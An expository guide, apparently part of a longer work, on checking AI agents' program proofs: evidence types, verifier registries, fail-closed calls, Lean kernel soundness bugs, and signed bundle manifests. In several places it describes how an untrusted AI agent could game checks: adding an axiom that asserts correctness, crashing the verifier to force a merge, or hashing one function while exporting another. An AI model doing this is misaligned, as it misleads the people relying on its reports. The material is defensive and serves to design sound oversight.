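| Proof checked by a kernel | The specification holds for every allowed input | Every step | Milliseconds to seconds, sometimes longer | The proof's model of the language or machine may be wrong |
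| Solver's bare "yes" | The same, if the solver is right | Nothing, short of running a solver again | As much as the original search | A very large program to trust |
| Solver's answer with a certificate | A particular formula holds | Every step | Microseconds to seconds | The formula may not match the program |
| Type-checker's acceptance | Whatever the types express, for every input | The whole check | Low, much like compiling | Types seldom express the full requirement |
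| Exhaustive search up to a bound | No violation within the bound | The search, by repeating it | Rises steeply with the bound | Anything beyond the bound |
| Recorded tests | Correct results on the inputs tried | The results, by running the tests again | The tests' running time | All other inputs |
| Signed statement | The holder of a key stated that a check passed | The signature | Negligible | The signer may be wrong, dishonest or hacked |

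*Certifying the Synthesis of Heap-Manipulating Programs*, by Watanabe, Gopinathan and colleagues, describes the extra work needed when a solver answers "yes" without giving a proof. They worked with SuSLik, a tool that generates programs from specifications. SuSLik is too large to verify, so they made it produce a proof with each program for the proof assistant Coq to check. Checking a proof took 2 to 20 seconds with two of the three verification frameworks they tried, and longer with the third. But SuSLik relied on an automatic solver for many small logical questions, and the solver answered only yes or no. Coq needs a proof of each such fact, so the group had to extract the facts and have another tool prove them. Some of the harder examples needed manual help.

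A solver's "yes" is still useful evidence even without a proof. Dafny and Verus normally accept such answers, and a relying party can run the solver again with the same version and settings. However, this repeats both the search and any mistake the solver made.

A certificate removes the need to trust the solver. Linux offers a current example. It lets users load small programs, in a format called eBPF, into the operating-system kernel, which first analyzes each program for safety. The kernel tracks the possible range of each number separately, so it rejects some safe programs. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) describes a program with an 800-byte buffer. One call writes *u* bytes to the buffer, and the next writes at most 800 − *u* bytes, starting at position *u*. The second write can't go past byte 800, since *u* + (800 − *u*) = 800. But the kernel's analysis establishes only that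 *u* and 800 − *u* each lie between 0 and 800, so it calculates that the second write might reach byte 1,600, and the kernel rejects the program.

BCF, a framework that Sun (2025), in *[PATCH RFC 00/17] bpf*, proposed to the Linux developers, gives the program a second chance. The kernel writes the formula "the program gets here and the write goes past byte 800" and sends it to a solver outside the kernel. If no input can make the formula true, the solver returns a certificate that derives a contradiction from it step by step. For the buffer program, the certificate has 33 steps and takes up 852 bytes. It certifies one run of the solver, but because the formula covers every value of *u*, it is also a proof about every run of the eBPF program.

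Nobody needs to trust the solver's more than 500,000 lines of code, because the kernel needs only a checker of about 5,000 lines. Sun reports that the kernel could then accept 403 of 512 previously rejected programs, and that the largest certificates, up to 8.4 megabytes, took about three seconds to check. Most certificates are far smaller, and Cai and colleagues found that 98.6% took about 12 to 13 microseconds to check. They also found 13 bugs in the BCF checker, so they built a replacement with its own proof.

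Types need almost no separate certificate. *A formally verified compiler back-end* notes that if the property is type safety, the certificate consists of type annotations and the checker is an ordinary type-checker, as when Java checks compiled code before running it. But types are limited in what they can express. A type can require the list function to return an integer, but the faulty version already does that. Refinement types attach a condition to a type, such as "an integer between 0 and 255", and with strong enough conditions the type-checker has to do the work of a prover.

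An exhaustive search finds only the faults that appear within its bound. Searching all 155 nonempty lists of up to three numbers from −2 to 2 exposes the faulty list function, because it returns 0 for the list that contains only −1. Searching the 155 such lists with numbers from 0 to 4 finds no fault, because the function handles every one correctly. A relying party should therefore ask what range of numbers the search covered, as well as the maximum list length.

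Recorded tests are much stronger evidence if the relying party can rerun them. Otherwise, it has to take the producer's word that they passed. How far the results generalize to other inputs depends on how the tests were chosen.

A signed statement shows only which key signed it. Still, a signed statement from an independent laboratory that ran a week-long check may be the best evidence a small company can afford. The company should record it as the laboratory's claim, not as a proof.

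### One claim that needs several kinds

Metere wants to show that an agent skill uses only the capabilities it declares, such as reading files in a certain folder or contacting a certain website. A skill can act through its scripts, which are ordinary programs, or through the language model that reads its instructions and chooses what to request. Metere argues that no analysis of the skill's text can predict the model's requests, so the scripts and the model need different kinds of evidence.

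For the scripts, Metere proposes *abstract interpretation*, which runs a program on summaries of values instead of actual values. A file path might become "anything in this folder". The analysis produces a list of everything the script could do, and the verifier compares this list with what the skill declared. If the script uses a construct the analysis can't follow, the analysis assumes the construct could do anything.

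Every request from the model has to pass through a single function whose refinement type admits only declared capabilities. This works however the model behaves, but it does not show what a script does once it has started, which the analysis of the scripts covers.

The third method is a bounded search over whole sessions. A solver looks for any sequence of up to *K* requests in which something in the world changes without a matching approved request in the log. Metere suggests setting *K* to about 100 and using a runtime check for longer sessions.

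In the worked example, a skill fetches a web page and summarizes it. Its declaration lists contacting a website and reading from a cache folder, but the analysis shows that the script also writes to the folder. The operator can then add write access to the declaration or change the script.

Metere built the scheme and released code that passes 53 unit tests and includes a demonstration skill, but the code replaces each of the heavy tools with something simpler. It checks scripts with text-pattern scanners instead of abstract interpretation. This matters because the soundness theorem assumes an analysis that never misses an effect, and a pattern can miss a call written in an unusual form. The code also replaces the refinement type with a run-time check, which matters less because the check still blocks undeclared requests.

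A program that tries every sequence has replaced the solver. With *d* declared capabilities and *K* requests, there are (*d* + 1)^*K* sequences, so 10 capabilities and 8 requests give about 214 million, which a computer can check. The worked example has 3 capabilities and 100 requests, which give about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ sequences, so it would need the solver. The unit tests show that the parts behave as intended on small cases, but they don't measure how often the scanners miss something in real skills.

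The theorem that combines the three methods is also slightly too strong. Metere's definition of containment counts every request in a session, including refused ones, and the model can always make a request that the system will refuse. The argument supports the more useful claim that the system carries out no undeclared action, provided that the analysis is sound and every request passes through the one function.

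### When the program must stay secret

To re-check a proof, the relying party normally has to read both the proof and the program, which a vendor may not want to disclose. *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (2026) notes that the proof alone could leak details of a system's architecture or security. A *zero-knowledge proof* avoids this by convincing the relying party that a statement is true without revealing why.

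Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, proposes to attach such proofs to the actions of AI agents. The method first turns the specification into arithmetic, with 0 for true and any positive number for false. The equation *t* = *t*′ becomes (*t* − *t*′)², which is 0 exactly when the two are equal. "And" becomes addition and "or" becomes multiplication. For a list of three numbers, the requirement that the result *r* be in the list turns into

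(*r* − *a*₁)² · (*r* − *a*₂)² · (*r* − *a*₃)² = 0

For the list −4, −2, −9, the correct result −2 gives 4 · 0 · 49 = 0, and the faulty result 0 gives 16 · 4 · 81 = 5,184. The requirement that no element exceed *r* adds 0 if it holds and 1 if it doesn't, so the total is 0 only when both requirements hold.

The producer then uses a SNARK. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (2026) explains that this type of cryptographic proof shows that somebody performed a computation correctly, so nobody else has to repeat it. With the zero-knowledge option, the relying party can confirm that the total is 0 without seeing the list or the result.

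This certifies one answer. To certify a secret program for all inputs, the producer would have to show that it has a valid formal proof about the program. The Zkunsat protocol does part of this by showing that a logical formula has no solution without revealing the proof. It is slower than ordinary checking, and its memory use grows with the fully expanded size of the proof. In proof-carrying code, the relying party derives the formula from the code, which it can't do if the program is secret. The cryptographic proof would therefore also have to show that the formula was derived correctly from the program with the given hash.

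Gabbay's paper gives the mathematics and an outline, and leaves questions of specification, auditing and deployment to a full implementation. Gabbay also points out that the certificate doesn't show that the specification is the right one. If the relying party already has the program and an ordinary proof that takes milliseconds to check, a cryptographic proof only adds computation and further assumptions.

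### How to choose

A relying party can narrow the options in this order:

1. Decide what the claim must cover. If the program has to be right on every input before anyone runs it, the candidates are a proof, a solver's answer or a type check. If somebody can inspect each answer before using it, look for a certificate like the one for sorting.
2. Pick the simplest kind that can express the property. There is no reason to commission a proof of something that a type-checker already guarantees.
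3. Consider what a wrong acceptance would cost. A solver's bare "yes" is probably enough for an internal tool whose mistakes are easy to undo. For code that runs inside an operating-system kernel, insist on a certificate and a small checker.
4. Multiply the cost of one check by the number of checks. Twenty seconds is nothing for a library that a team merges once, but far too long for a plug-in that loads on every page.
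5. If the budget runs out, reduce the claim. A team might prove that a payment function never charges anyone twice, and rely on tests for the layout of the receipt.
6. Accept a signed statement when re-checking is impossible or too expensive. Ask for a cryptographic proof only if the program must stay secret and the stakes justify the extra work.

For the list function, the relying party wants a guarantee that covers every nonempty list. Types can't express that guarantee, and a certificate would save no work, which leaves a proof or a solver's answer. Judging by the results on the much harder VeriContest problems, a proof is now easy enough to produce that it is the obvious choice.

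## Registering a verifier and testing that it can refuse

The agent will send a proof that its list function meets the specification, and a tool has to check it. If the tool accepts bad proofs, the work on the specification and the evidence was wasted. The relying party should therefore pick the tool before the proof arrives, decide how to interpret its output, and test whether it rejects the proofs it should reject.

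### What an entry contains

A registry entry describes one version of one verifier. The table shows what a small company might record if the agent writes the list function in Lean. The verifier is Lean's official kernel, the system's core proof checker. Its version and test results come from Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "official"*, a page on a public site that runs many Lean checkers on the same tests. The company, its time limit and the approval date are fictional.

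| Field | Entry for the list function's verifier |
|---|---|
| Tool | Lean 4 official kernel, written in C++ |
| Version | v4.35.0 |
| Hash | SHA-256 value of the installed program file |
| Languages | Lean; code in other languages needs a translation into Lean first |
| Properties | Any statement about a function's results that Lean can express, for all allowed inputs; nothing about speed or memory use |
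| Evidence format | A lean4export file containing the function, the theorem and the proof |
| Assumptions | The theorem is the approved specification; the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms; the compiler translates the function faithfully; no code from the producer runs in the kernel's process |
| Known defects | None that the owner knows of in this version; versions up to 4.33.0 could accept false theorems |
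| Test results | Rejected 97 of 97 invalid proofs, accepted 150 of 150 valid ones |
| Time limit | 60 seconds |
| Owner | The company's build team |
| Status | Approved on 1 December 2026 |

The entry needs both a version and a hash. Security notices refer to versions. For example, VulnCheck's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* lists every Lean release before 4.32.2 as affected. The hash is needed to identify the file that runs, because anybody can build a different program and give it the same version number.

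Every claim that cites the entry includes the assumptions as its part *A*. The assumption about axioms is easy to overlook. An axiom is a statement that the kernel accepts without proof, so an agent that can't prove the function correct could add an axiom stating that it is. The kernel would accept the resulting proof, so a check outside the kernel has to list the axioms and reject the extra one. The kernel also confirms only that a proof establishes the theorem in the file. A separate check has to compare that theorem with the approved specification, like the byte-for-byte match that Serbanuta and colleagues required.

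The entry should include defects in old versions even after they are fixed, because the company may still rely on proofs that an old version accepted. The status is "approved", "suspended" (no new acceptances during an investigation) or "withdrawn".

### Calling the verifier

The company's build system starts the kernel as a separate program and has to interpret whatever comes back. *An External Verifier Contract for Agent Authorization Decisions* (Kondoju, 2026) proposes rules for such calls. It is an individual Internet-Draft, which means it is one person's proposal rather than a standard, and it expires on 22 January 2027. Its verifiers authorize an AI agent's actions instead of checking programs, but the caller (the "host"), like the build system, must act on the answer of a tool it didn't build.

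The host starts the verifier, writes one request to it and closes the input. The verifier writes one answer, "allow" or "deny", and exits. The host must then treat all of these outcomes as "deny":

- The verifier exceeds the time limit. The host also has to kill it.
- The verifier crashes, or exits with a code other than 0, which by convention signals an error.
- The answer is empty, too long or not in the required format.
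- The output contains two answers, or extra text before or after the answer.
- The verdict is something other than "allow" or "deny".

A *fail-closed* system treats every verifier failure, including a crash, as a refusal. This matters because the producer writes the evidence and so has some control over how the verifier fails. If the build system merged code unless the kernel rejected it, an agent without a valid proof could get its code merged by sending a file that makes the kernel run out of memory. Under the fail-closed rule, that crash would block the merge.

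An error code overrides even a well-formed "allow" because it means the verifier could not produce a trustworthy verdict. Kondoju singles this case out because an implementer may be tempted to trust the written answer. Two answers in a row count as a refusal because a carelessly written host might read only the first.

The host must not rely on the verifier's description of itself. The verifier's answer can include a field for the type of proof it checks, but nothing authenticates that field. A build system should identify the verifier by the file it started, after comparing that file's hash with the registry entry.

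The draft comes with a test suite for hosts, consisting of 26 small stand-in verifiers. Twenty of them break exactly one rule each, for example by sending a valid "allow" after the deadline, and the host has to refuse each time and give the right reason. If a verifier floods the host with output and the host refuses only because it can't parse the text, the suite flags the mistake, since the host's size limit may not work. Two hosts, one in JavaScript and one in Rust, pass the whole suite, although the draft's own project maintains both.

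A verifier that fails closed will refuse some correct programs because their proofs take too long to check. Kondoju recommends a limit of 10 seconds, which is reasonable for checking a credential but not for a large proof. Lean's official kernel takes about 34 minutes of processor time to check Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"* sets the limit at 68.7 minutes. The time limit therefore belongs in the registry entry, not in the build system's general settings.

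### Who supplies the checking code

In the simplest design, the relying party keeps its own list of tools, and each verdict cites the entries it depends on. *Beyond Natural Language* (He and Liu, 2026) applies this design to scientific claims. It describes Lara, a language in which a research agent writes down a claim, the evidence for it and the objections to it. Lara sends the provable steps in the argument to "backends", which are small checkers with version numbers. In the paper's example, the backend `ord@1` checks that a baseline score of 0.71 is lower than a new method's score of 0.74.

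Each Lara program lists its backends at the top, along with the hash of the research record and the policy version. The status Lara computes for a claim, such as "justified" or "defeated", holds only for those backends, that record and that policy version. If `ord@1` turns out to be faulty, a search for its name should find every status that used it. He and Liu also separate the checked step from the conclusion people draw from it. An objection can defeat the claim that the new method is better without changing the checked fact that 0.71 is less than 0.74. A registry of program verifiers could copy all of this, but it would also have to tie each backend's name to the hash of a file, because a name like `ord@1` is only a label.

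A fixed list of verifiers is inconvenient if new kinds of evidence keep appearing. This happens in remote attestation, where a computer's hardware signs a description of the software running on it and each manufacturer uses its own format. *TrustMee* (Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) starts from Trustee, an open-source framework with 11 built-in verifiers for such formats. A bug in any of them can compromise the checks for all the others. In TrustMee, the evidence instead comes with its own verifier or a reference the host can use to fetch one.

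TrustMee guards against a producer whose verifier accepts everything by treating whether the verifier's code is safe to run and whether to trust its result as separate questions.

For safety, the host runs the supplied verifier in a *sandbox*, an environment that isolates a program from the rest of the computer. The sandbox limits the verifier's computation and prevents it from reaching the host's signing key or interfering with other verifiers. If the host doesn't know who signed the verifier, the sandbox also blocks network access.

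To decide whether to believe the verifier's answer, the host computes the verifier's hash and records who signed it. A policy states which hashes or signers are acceptable for which evidence. The host must choose that policy without looking at the verifier's output, because a malicious verifier could get the policy for Intel by describing its evidence as Intel's. Although the producer supplies the verifier, the relying party decides whether to accept it, and its registry can be as short as a list of hashes.

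A policy can list a verifier's hash, which admits exactly one version, or its signer, which admits everything the signer publishes. Listing the signer saves work when a manufacturer updates its verifier, but it also lets an attacker send an old signed version with a known defect. TrustMee's signatures expire for this reason, and a host can also check whether the signer has revoked one. For proofs about programs, hashes are probably the better choice, since few companies need a new verifier on the day it comes out. Sadri Sinaki and colleagues acknowledge that neither option detects errors in an authorized verifier.

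*AGORA* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) proposes a public service that lets anybody help check compiled programs for security properties, such as that a program accesses only its own region of memory. Any participant may supply an analysis of the program, and a small trusted component checks the analysis and produces formulas. A solution to one of these formulas is a possible violation. Participants then try to solve the formulas with any solver. If somebody submits a solution, the service confirms it by substituting the values into the formula and marks the program as insecure.

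A report that no solution exists is much harder to confirm, because a participant could send it without doing any work. AGORA therefore mixes in formulas whose solutions it already knows, and it counts a submission only if the participant solved all of them. Every submission then includes a new test of whether the solver can find a violation.

The service publishes the analyses, the formulas and the number of reports for each function, so anyone can repeat the work. Chen and colleagues also calculate how many reports a user should want. Suppose that each report has a 70% chance of coming from a solving method that nobody has yet used on the function, and that the user wants at least 10 different methods. With 21 reports, the probability is

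1 − Σ C(21, *k*) · 0.7^*k* · 0.3^(21 − *k*) ≈ 0.991, with *k* running from 0 to 9

The 70% is the weak part of this calculation. The number of solvers is limited, so each new report is less likely than the last to come from a new one. Ten different solvers can also share a mistake. The count is a useful measure of how hard people have looked, but a certificate like those in the Linux example would settle the matter. Chen and colleagues decided against requiring certificates because many solvers can't produce them. They also haven't built the parts of AGORA that create and disguise the known formulas, so nobody has tested whether participants could tell the known formulas from the others.

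### Running independent checkers on the same proofs

Lean's developers encourage people to write rival checkers. They argue in a presentation that disagreements between two independent kernels expose bugs that neither would catch alone. The Lean Kernel Arena exists to find such disagreements. Breitner (2026) listed five checkers in *Kernel Arena Update* in February. By late November there were 36, in languages ranging from Rust to COBOL.

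The arena gives each checker 97 invalid proofs, 150 valid ones and 30 corner cases for which either answer is acceptable. It ranks checkers first by how few invalid proofs they accept, then by how few valid ones they reject, and then by speed. This is the right order for a registry too, because a checker that accepts invalid proofs defeats the purpose of checking, which is worse than being slow.

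A registry shouldn't rely on a developer's description of a checker instead of testing it. Of the 36 checkers, 27 accepted none of the invalid proofs, and the other nine accepted between one and six. One of the nine, vow-lean-kernel, accepted two, although Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"* describes the same version as "sound-by-construction on what it accepts".

Two checkers can disagree about a proof only if their implementations differ. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* states that lean4lean derives directly from the official kernel's code, and calls it "not really an independent implementation". Lean4lean's perfect record on the 97 invalid proofs therefore adds less confidence than the same record from an unrelated checker.

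On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. He had produced it with AI assistance. Lean's official kernel accepted the disproof because a check was missing for one unusual kind of type definition. skybrian-links' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, which reproduces parts of an account by Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, explains that the checker lean4lean had the same defect because it had copied that part of the official kernel. The independent checker nanoda did not have the defect, but a week-old version still accepted the disproof because of an unrelated bug that was already fixed in the current version.

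The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1 (2026-08-21)* (2026) describes a second defect that let the official kernel accept a false theorem. This time it was nanoda that also accepted the bogus proof, while Lean's developers believe that lean4lean would not have. The same release fixed a different defect whose known exploits nanoda rejected.

A company that required the official kernel and a current nanoda to agree would have been safe in July but not from the first of the August defects. Requiring agreement is still worthwhile, because a false proof then has to pass two sets of code. But both checkers must be up to date, and the registry should record which ones share code. Even unrelated kernels leave some things untested, such as whether the theorem is the one people wanted to prove.

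### Who can admit, suspend or withdraw a verifier

Only the relying party, or a team that answers to it, should have the right to admit a verifier. The tool's developer can supply the declarations in the entry, but the producer should have no say. TrustMee divides the work similarly: the manufacturer writes and signs the verifier, the operator of the checking service sets its policy, and the relying party sees the verifier's hash and makes the final decision.

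Suspending a verifier should be much easier than admitting one. Any one maintainer should be able to suspend a verifier on a credible report that it accepted something false, without waiting for a meeting or a full diagnosis. Acting on a mistaken report delays merging by a day or two, while ignoring a correct one may mean the company goes on accepting programs that don't work. Reinstating the verifier should require a new version or an explanation of the false alarm, followed by the full set of admission tests.

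The July defect shows how fast this needs to be. Kumar's disproof had been public for three days when Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of "False", from which any theorem follows. Lean's developers pushed a fix one hour after that report. Most of the exposure therefore came before anyone had diagnosed the problem, when the only sign of it was a surprising result that the kernel had accepted.

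The agents that write proofs may also be good at finding such defects. Patrick Hulin found an earlier bug with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026). Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used internal models to find one of the August defects, and an OpenAI agent then produced two distinct exploits for it. An untrusted producer with similar abilities might find a bug before the maintainers do, so a registry cannot assume that only experts will trigger kernel defects.

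When a defect does come to light, the company has to deal with its earlier acceptances:

1. Compare the notice's version range with the registry and suspend every affected entry.
2. Find every claim that cites one of those entries and mark it as unconfirmed.
3. Run a corrected verifier on the stored evidence.
4. Reissue the claims that pass, with the new version in them. Withdraw the rest and tell whoever runs those programs.

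Keeping the evidence lets the company run the check again, which takes seconds for a ten-line function and about half an hour for all of Mathlib. If the company had kept only a signed statement that the check had passed, it would have to ask the producer for the proof or drop the claim.

An unconfirmed claim may still be true. According to de Moura's account, only code that sends definitions straight to the kernel could reach the July defect, because Lean's ordinary front end catches the error. People writing proofs in the normal way would not have triggered it by accident, so a company with thousands of claims could start with those from untrusted agents. It should also upgrade every checker it relies on, since The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) recommends both the latest nanoda and the corrected kernel to anyone who expects malicious proofs.

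Some defects make a verifier refuse valid proofs. These defects cast no doubt on earlier acceptances, so the only response needed is to let producers resubmit the refused proofs.

Kondoju's draft leaves revocation to the verifier's vendor or another specification. That keeps the interface small, but a company that adopts the draft has to build its own revocation process.

### Testing a verifier before admission

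The first test is a case that the verifier should accept, such as a correct list function with a valid proof. Without it, a verifier that refuses everything would look perfect. Then come cases that it should refuse. For the list function, these could be:

- the faulty function that starts at 0, with the proof for the correct function
- the correct function, with one step missing from its proof
- a valid proof of a different theorem
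- a proof that relies on an extra axiom
- an empty evidence file

The kernel alone will not catch the third and fourth cases, so the company has to test the whole command that its build system calls, including the theorem comparison and the axiom check.

Each bad case should differ from the good one in only one way, so that a refusal shows which check worked. Several of the arena's tests come in such pairs. One pair consists of a valid proof about adding numbers and an invalid proof of nearly the same size.

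A crash counts as a refusal in everyday use, but it can't count as one in a test because it doesn't show whether the verifier can recognize a bad proof. The arena records crashes and timeouts as "declined" and gives no credit for them. Hill, whose bundle format came up earlier, twice ran a test in which the verifier appeared to refuse all 16 tampered bundles. Both times, the verifier had never started, and the test script had counted the startup error as a correct refusal.

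### Checks that pass without checking

Hill calls it a *vacuous pass* when a verifier accepts without examining what it was supposed to check. This usually happens because a file is missing, a search matches nothing, or a default setting treats an unknown value as harmless, and the program continues as if it had found no problem.

The clearest independent case is CVE-2022-35929, a flaw in cosign, a widely used tool for checking signed statements about software. Users can check with cosign that a program has a valid statement of a particular type. Because of the flaw, cosign could report success when the program had no statement of that type, as long as it had some other statement with a valid signature. A company checking for signed test results might have seen a program pass with only a signed list of its components.

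Hill also cites a study by Ami and colleagues of nine tools that look for misuse of cryptography. One of them, CryptoGuard, analyzed only 871 of 2,515 altered Android apps until the researchers patched it, because it didn't handle apps whose code is split across several files. It raised no alerts for the code it hadn't analyzed, so a user would have assumed that code was clean.

Ordinary tests often miss vacuous passes because they cover only the attacks somebody thought of. Hill learned this after an outside engineer, Giulio D'Erme, audited Hill's verifier and got it to accept bundles with false results. Hill merged D'Erme's fixes and then found four more defects by hand. He then measured how many of the verifier's refusals were protected by a test.

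A verifier's source code contains *refusal statements*, lines that record a reason for rejecting a bundle. For example, one might reject the bundle if the proof's theorem differs from the approved specification. Hill's method deletes that line and runs all the tests. If a test fails, the tests protect the line. If every test still passes, the line could stop working without anyone noticing. The program then restores the line and moves on to the next one.

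| Stage | Refusal statements | Deletions that a test noticed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the four fixes | 112 | 37 | 33.0% |
| After fixing the four defects | 119 | 39 | 32.8% |
| After adding a test for each unprotected refusal | 119 | 112 | 94.1% |
| A later version | 143 | 143 | 100% |

At the start, 75 of the 112 refusal statements could be removed without any test failing. Some of these may have been lines that no bundle could trigger, but Hill later found only five such lines.

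Hill wrote 16 tampered bundles to prove that the verifier could refuse, but on their own they detected only 10 deletions of refusals from the verifier's code. They could have detected at most 16, because a bundle reveals a deletion only when the deleted refusal was the verifier's sole reason for rejecting it. If the verifier has two reasons, it still rejects the bundle after either one is deleted. Each new bad example can therefore cover at most one more refusal, while the verifier's code may gain refusals much faster.

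Fixing the four defects and adding a tampered bundle for each closed the holes but barely improved test coverage. The original 112 statements were as poorly protected as before, and the tests covered only two of the seven statements that the fixes added. Most teams do the same after an audit, and it can feel sufficient. Hill then wrote 75 tests, one for each refusal that had gone unnoticed at the start, and the share of statements covered rose to 94.1%.

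Hill points out that the last comparison somewhat overstates the method's benefit. A test written to fail when a certain line disappears will do so, so most of the gain was guaranteed. More convincing evidence came after Hill set the project to reject any change that brought the share below 94%. Soon after, it rejected one of Hill's own changes, which added a check without a test.

All of these figures come from Hill's measurements of his own system. He wrote the verifier, the tests and the measuring tool, and every bundle in the registry comes from his projects. D'Erme's audit is the only outside evidence. The 33% therefore does not indicate how other verifiers would score, though cosign has had the same kind of defect.

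The measuring tool's first run after the fixes was also a vacuous pass. It reported that the tests had detected all 119 deletions, but only because the test suite was already failing before the tool deleted anything. The tool now starts only if all tests pass on the unmodified verifier.

This kind of testing is quick enough to be a condition of admission. Hill's run over 143 statements took less than six minutes on a desktop chip, and a registry could require the score and the list of unprotected refusals with each new version. The verifier's owner has to run the tests or publish the source code so that others can.

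A score of 100% doesn't rule out missing refusals, because the test only deletes refusals that are already in the code. One of the four defects that Hill found by hand was a missing refusal. D'Erme later found another in the version that scored 143 out of 143, which accepted a bundle even though some of the evidence was not inside it. To look for missing refusals, a tester can start from the claim instead of the code. The verifier, or the system that calls it, should refuse if the program's hash is wrong, if the specification's hash is wrong, if the registry doesn't approve the verifier's version, or if an assumption doesn't hold. If the tester can't find the line that makes one of these refusals, somebody still needs to write it.

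## Assembling and checking a bundle

The agent has written a correct list function, and Lean's official kernel accepts the proof on the agent's computer. The company that ordered the function hasn't seen it or the proof. The company has an approved specification and a registry entry for the kernel, and it needs a package it can check without asking the agent anything.

### A manifest for the list function

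The manifest is a short text file included with the other files. This example uses made-up hashes cut to four digits (a real SHA-256 value has 64).

```
claim          maxOf meets MaxSpec for every allowed list
program        ListMax.lean      sha256:7d20…
specification  MaxSpec.lean      sha256:e41b…
proof          ListMax.export    sha256:0c95…
dependencies   Lean core library v4.35.0    sha256:b6f3…
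verifier       registry entry lean-official, v4.35.0    sha256:58ae…
command        check-proof --theorem maxOf_correct
settings       time limit 60 s; Lean's three standard axioms only
assumptions    the list has at least one number;
               the compiler translates maxOf faithfully;
               no code from the producer runs in the kernel's process
result         accepted, 3 December 2026
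signature      in manifest.sig, key agent-12
```

Each line rules out a particular substitution or omission.

| Line | What could happen without it |
|---|---|
| Claim | A reader mistakes a proof that the function always finishes for a proof that it returns the largest number |
| Program | The agent proves the correct function and ships the one that starts at 0 |
| Specification | The agent proves only that the result is in the list |
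| Proof | The proof fails at the company, and nobody can tell whether the agent sent a bad file or somebody changed it on the way |
| Dependencies | The company builds the function with another library version, in which something it calls behaves differently |
| Verifier | The acceptance came from an old kernel with a known defect |
| Command | The agent's run checked some other theorem in the same file |
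| Settings | The agent's run allowed an extra axiom |
| Assumptions | Somebody calls the function on an empty list |
| Result | A bundle from an unfinished run passes for a successful one |
| Signature | Somebody replaces a file and rewrites the manifest to match |

The registry entry also listed the assumptions that the theorem is the approved specification and that the proof uses only standard axioms. They are missing here because the company's command tests both.

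The program's hash has to come from the final file, after every tool has finished with it. In *SpecAgent*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared tools that add formal annotations to existing C programs. One tool, SpecGen, has a language model reproduce the whole program with annotations inserted. In their tests, it accidentally changed the source code of two projects, Contiki and Atomthreads, and so invalidated the properties it was supposed to help prove. A proof about the changed copy doesn't apply to the code that people run, and only comparing the two files reveals the problem. SpecAgent, the group's own tool, lets its agent edit only annotations.

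Lean's kernel reads the export, which contains the function, the theorem and the proof in Lean's internal form, and never reads `ListMax.lean` itself. An agent could therefore hash one function and export another. To catch this, the company's command builds the source files itself and compares the resulting function and theorem with those in the export. It runs the build in a sandbox because building a Lean file can run code that the file contains.

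The company should never run the command given in the manifest, because a hostile producer could name a script that prints "accepted". The manifest includes the command so that the company can compare it with the one in its own records and notice if the agent checked something else.

A bundle should include the assumptions line even when there are no assumptions to list. NVIDIA's *Artifact Verification*, a guide to checking the packages that its deployment tool aicr produces, applies the same rule to known security flaws. Each container image that NVIDIA releases comes with a document listing the flaws NVIDIA has judged harmless in that image. The document is included even when the list is empty, as it often is, so that users can distinguish "no exceptions" from a missing document.

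The signature covers only the manifest, which is enough because the manifest contains the hashes of everything else. The signature has to be in a separate file because adding it to the manifest would change the signed bytes.

### The company's procedure

1. **Check the signature.** The key must be on the company's list of known producers. Metere's command-line tool creates a new key if the operator doesn't supply one, which is fine for a demonstration. A signature from such a key can be perfectly valid and still identify nobody.

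2. **Recompute the hashes.** The company hashes every file it received and compares the values with the manifest.

3. **Refuse missing or unlisted files.** An unlisted file can do harm even if no listed file has changed, for example if the build picks it up as a configuration file. NVIDIA's tool treats the list of files as complete. It rejects any additional file or folder, and any link to a location elsewhere. Only the list itself and two signature files may be absent from the list.

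4. **Look up the verifier's status.** The company searches today's registry for the verifier's hash. An entry that was approved when the agent ran the check may have been suspended since.

5. **Confirm the specification.** The hash must match the specification that the company approved, taken from the company's own records. A copy inside the bundle proves nothing, because the agent supplied it.

6. **Run the check again.** The company uses its own copy of the kernel and its own command. A crash, a timeout or an unreadable answer counts as a refusal.

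7. **Apply the acceptance policy.** The kernel has confirmed the proof, but somebody still has to decide whether the assumptions are acceptable. If other parts of the program may pass an empty list, the company can require a test for emptiness before each call. It might also require a second checker for code that handles money.

8. **Record the decision.** The record contains the manifest's hash, the policy version, the registry status at the time, the outcome and the reason. Refusals belong in it too, because a producer whose bundles keep failing the same step deserves a closer look.

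In this order, the company finishes the simple comparisons before it runs anything in the bundle. Most faulty bundles will fail one of those comparisons within a second.

The acceptance policy needs a fixed minimum rating. NVIDIA's tool rates each bundle "verified", "attested", "unverified" (the files match the list, but there is no signature) or "unknown". By default, the tool works out the highest rating the bundle could reach and requires that one, so that it doesn't reject bundles left unsigned on purpose. But if an attacker changes a file, recomputes the list and deletes the signatures, the highest rating the bundle could reach is "unverified", so the altered bundle passes. Users can prevent this by setting the minimum to "verified".

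Under NVIDIA's rules, a broken signature gets the lowest rating, below a missing one. That makes sense, since a producer may have a reason not to sign, while a signature that doesn't match means something changed after signing. Metere's procedure is more lenient and only lowers the skill's rating, whichever step fails. This is reasonable if a solver ran out of time, but a file with the wrong hash should stop the process.

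### Accepting a signed result instead

Checking the list function's proof takes seconds, so the company has no reason to skip it. A signed attestation can replace the re-run when repeating the check would take days, the program has to stay secret, or five hundred teams need the same answer. The attestation should contain the same lines as the manifest, and the company still has to do everything else in the procedure.

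The company then trusts that the signer ran the named verifier on the files with those hashes, that nobody had tampered with the computer, that nobody else has the key, and that the signer would report a mistake it found later.

Occasional re-runs can limit the risk. Suppose 1% of a laboratory's attestations are false. If the company re-runs 300 chosen at random, it will find at least one false attestation with probability 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95. This catches a careless laboratory, but probably not one that lied once in ten thousand attestations.

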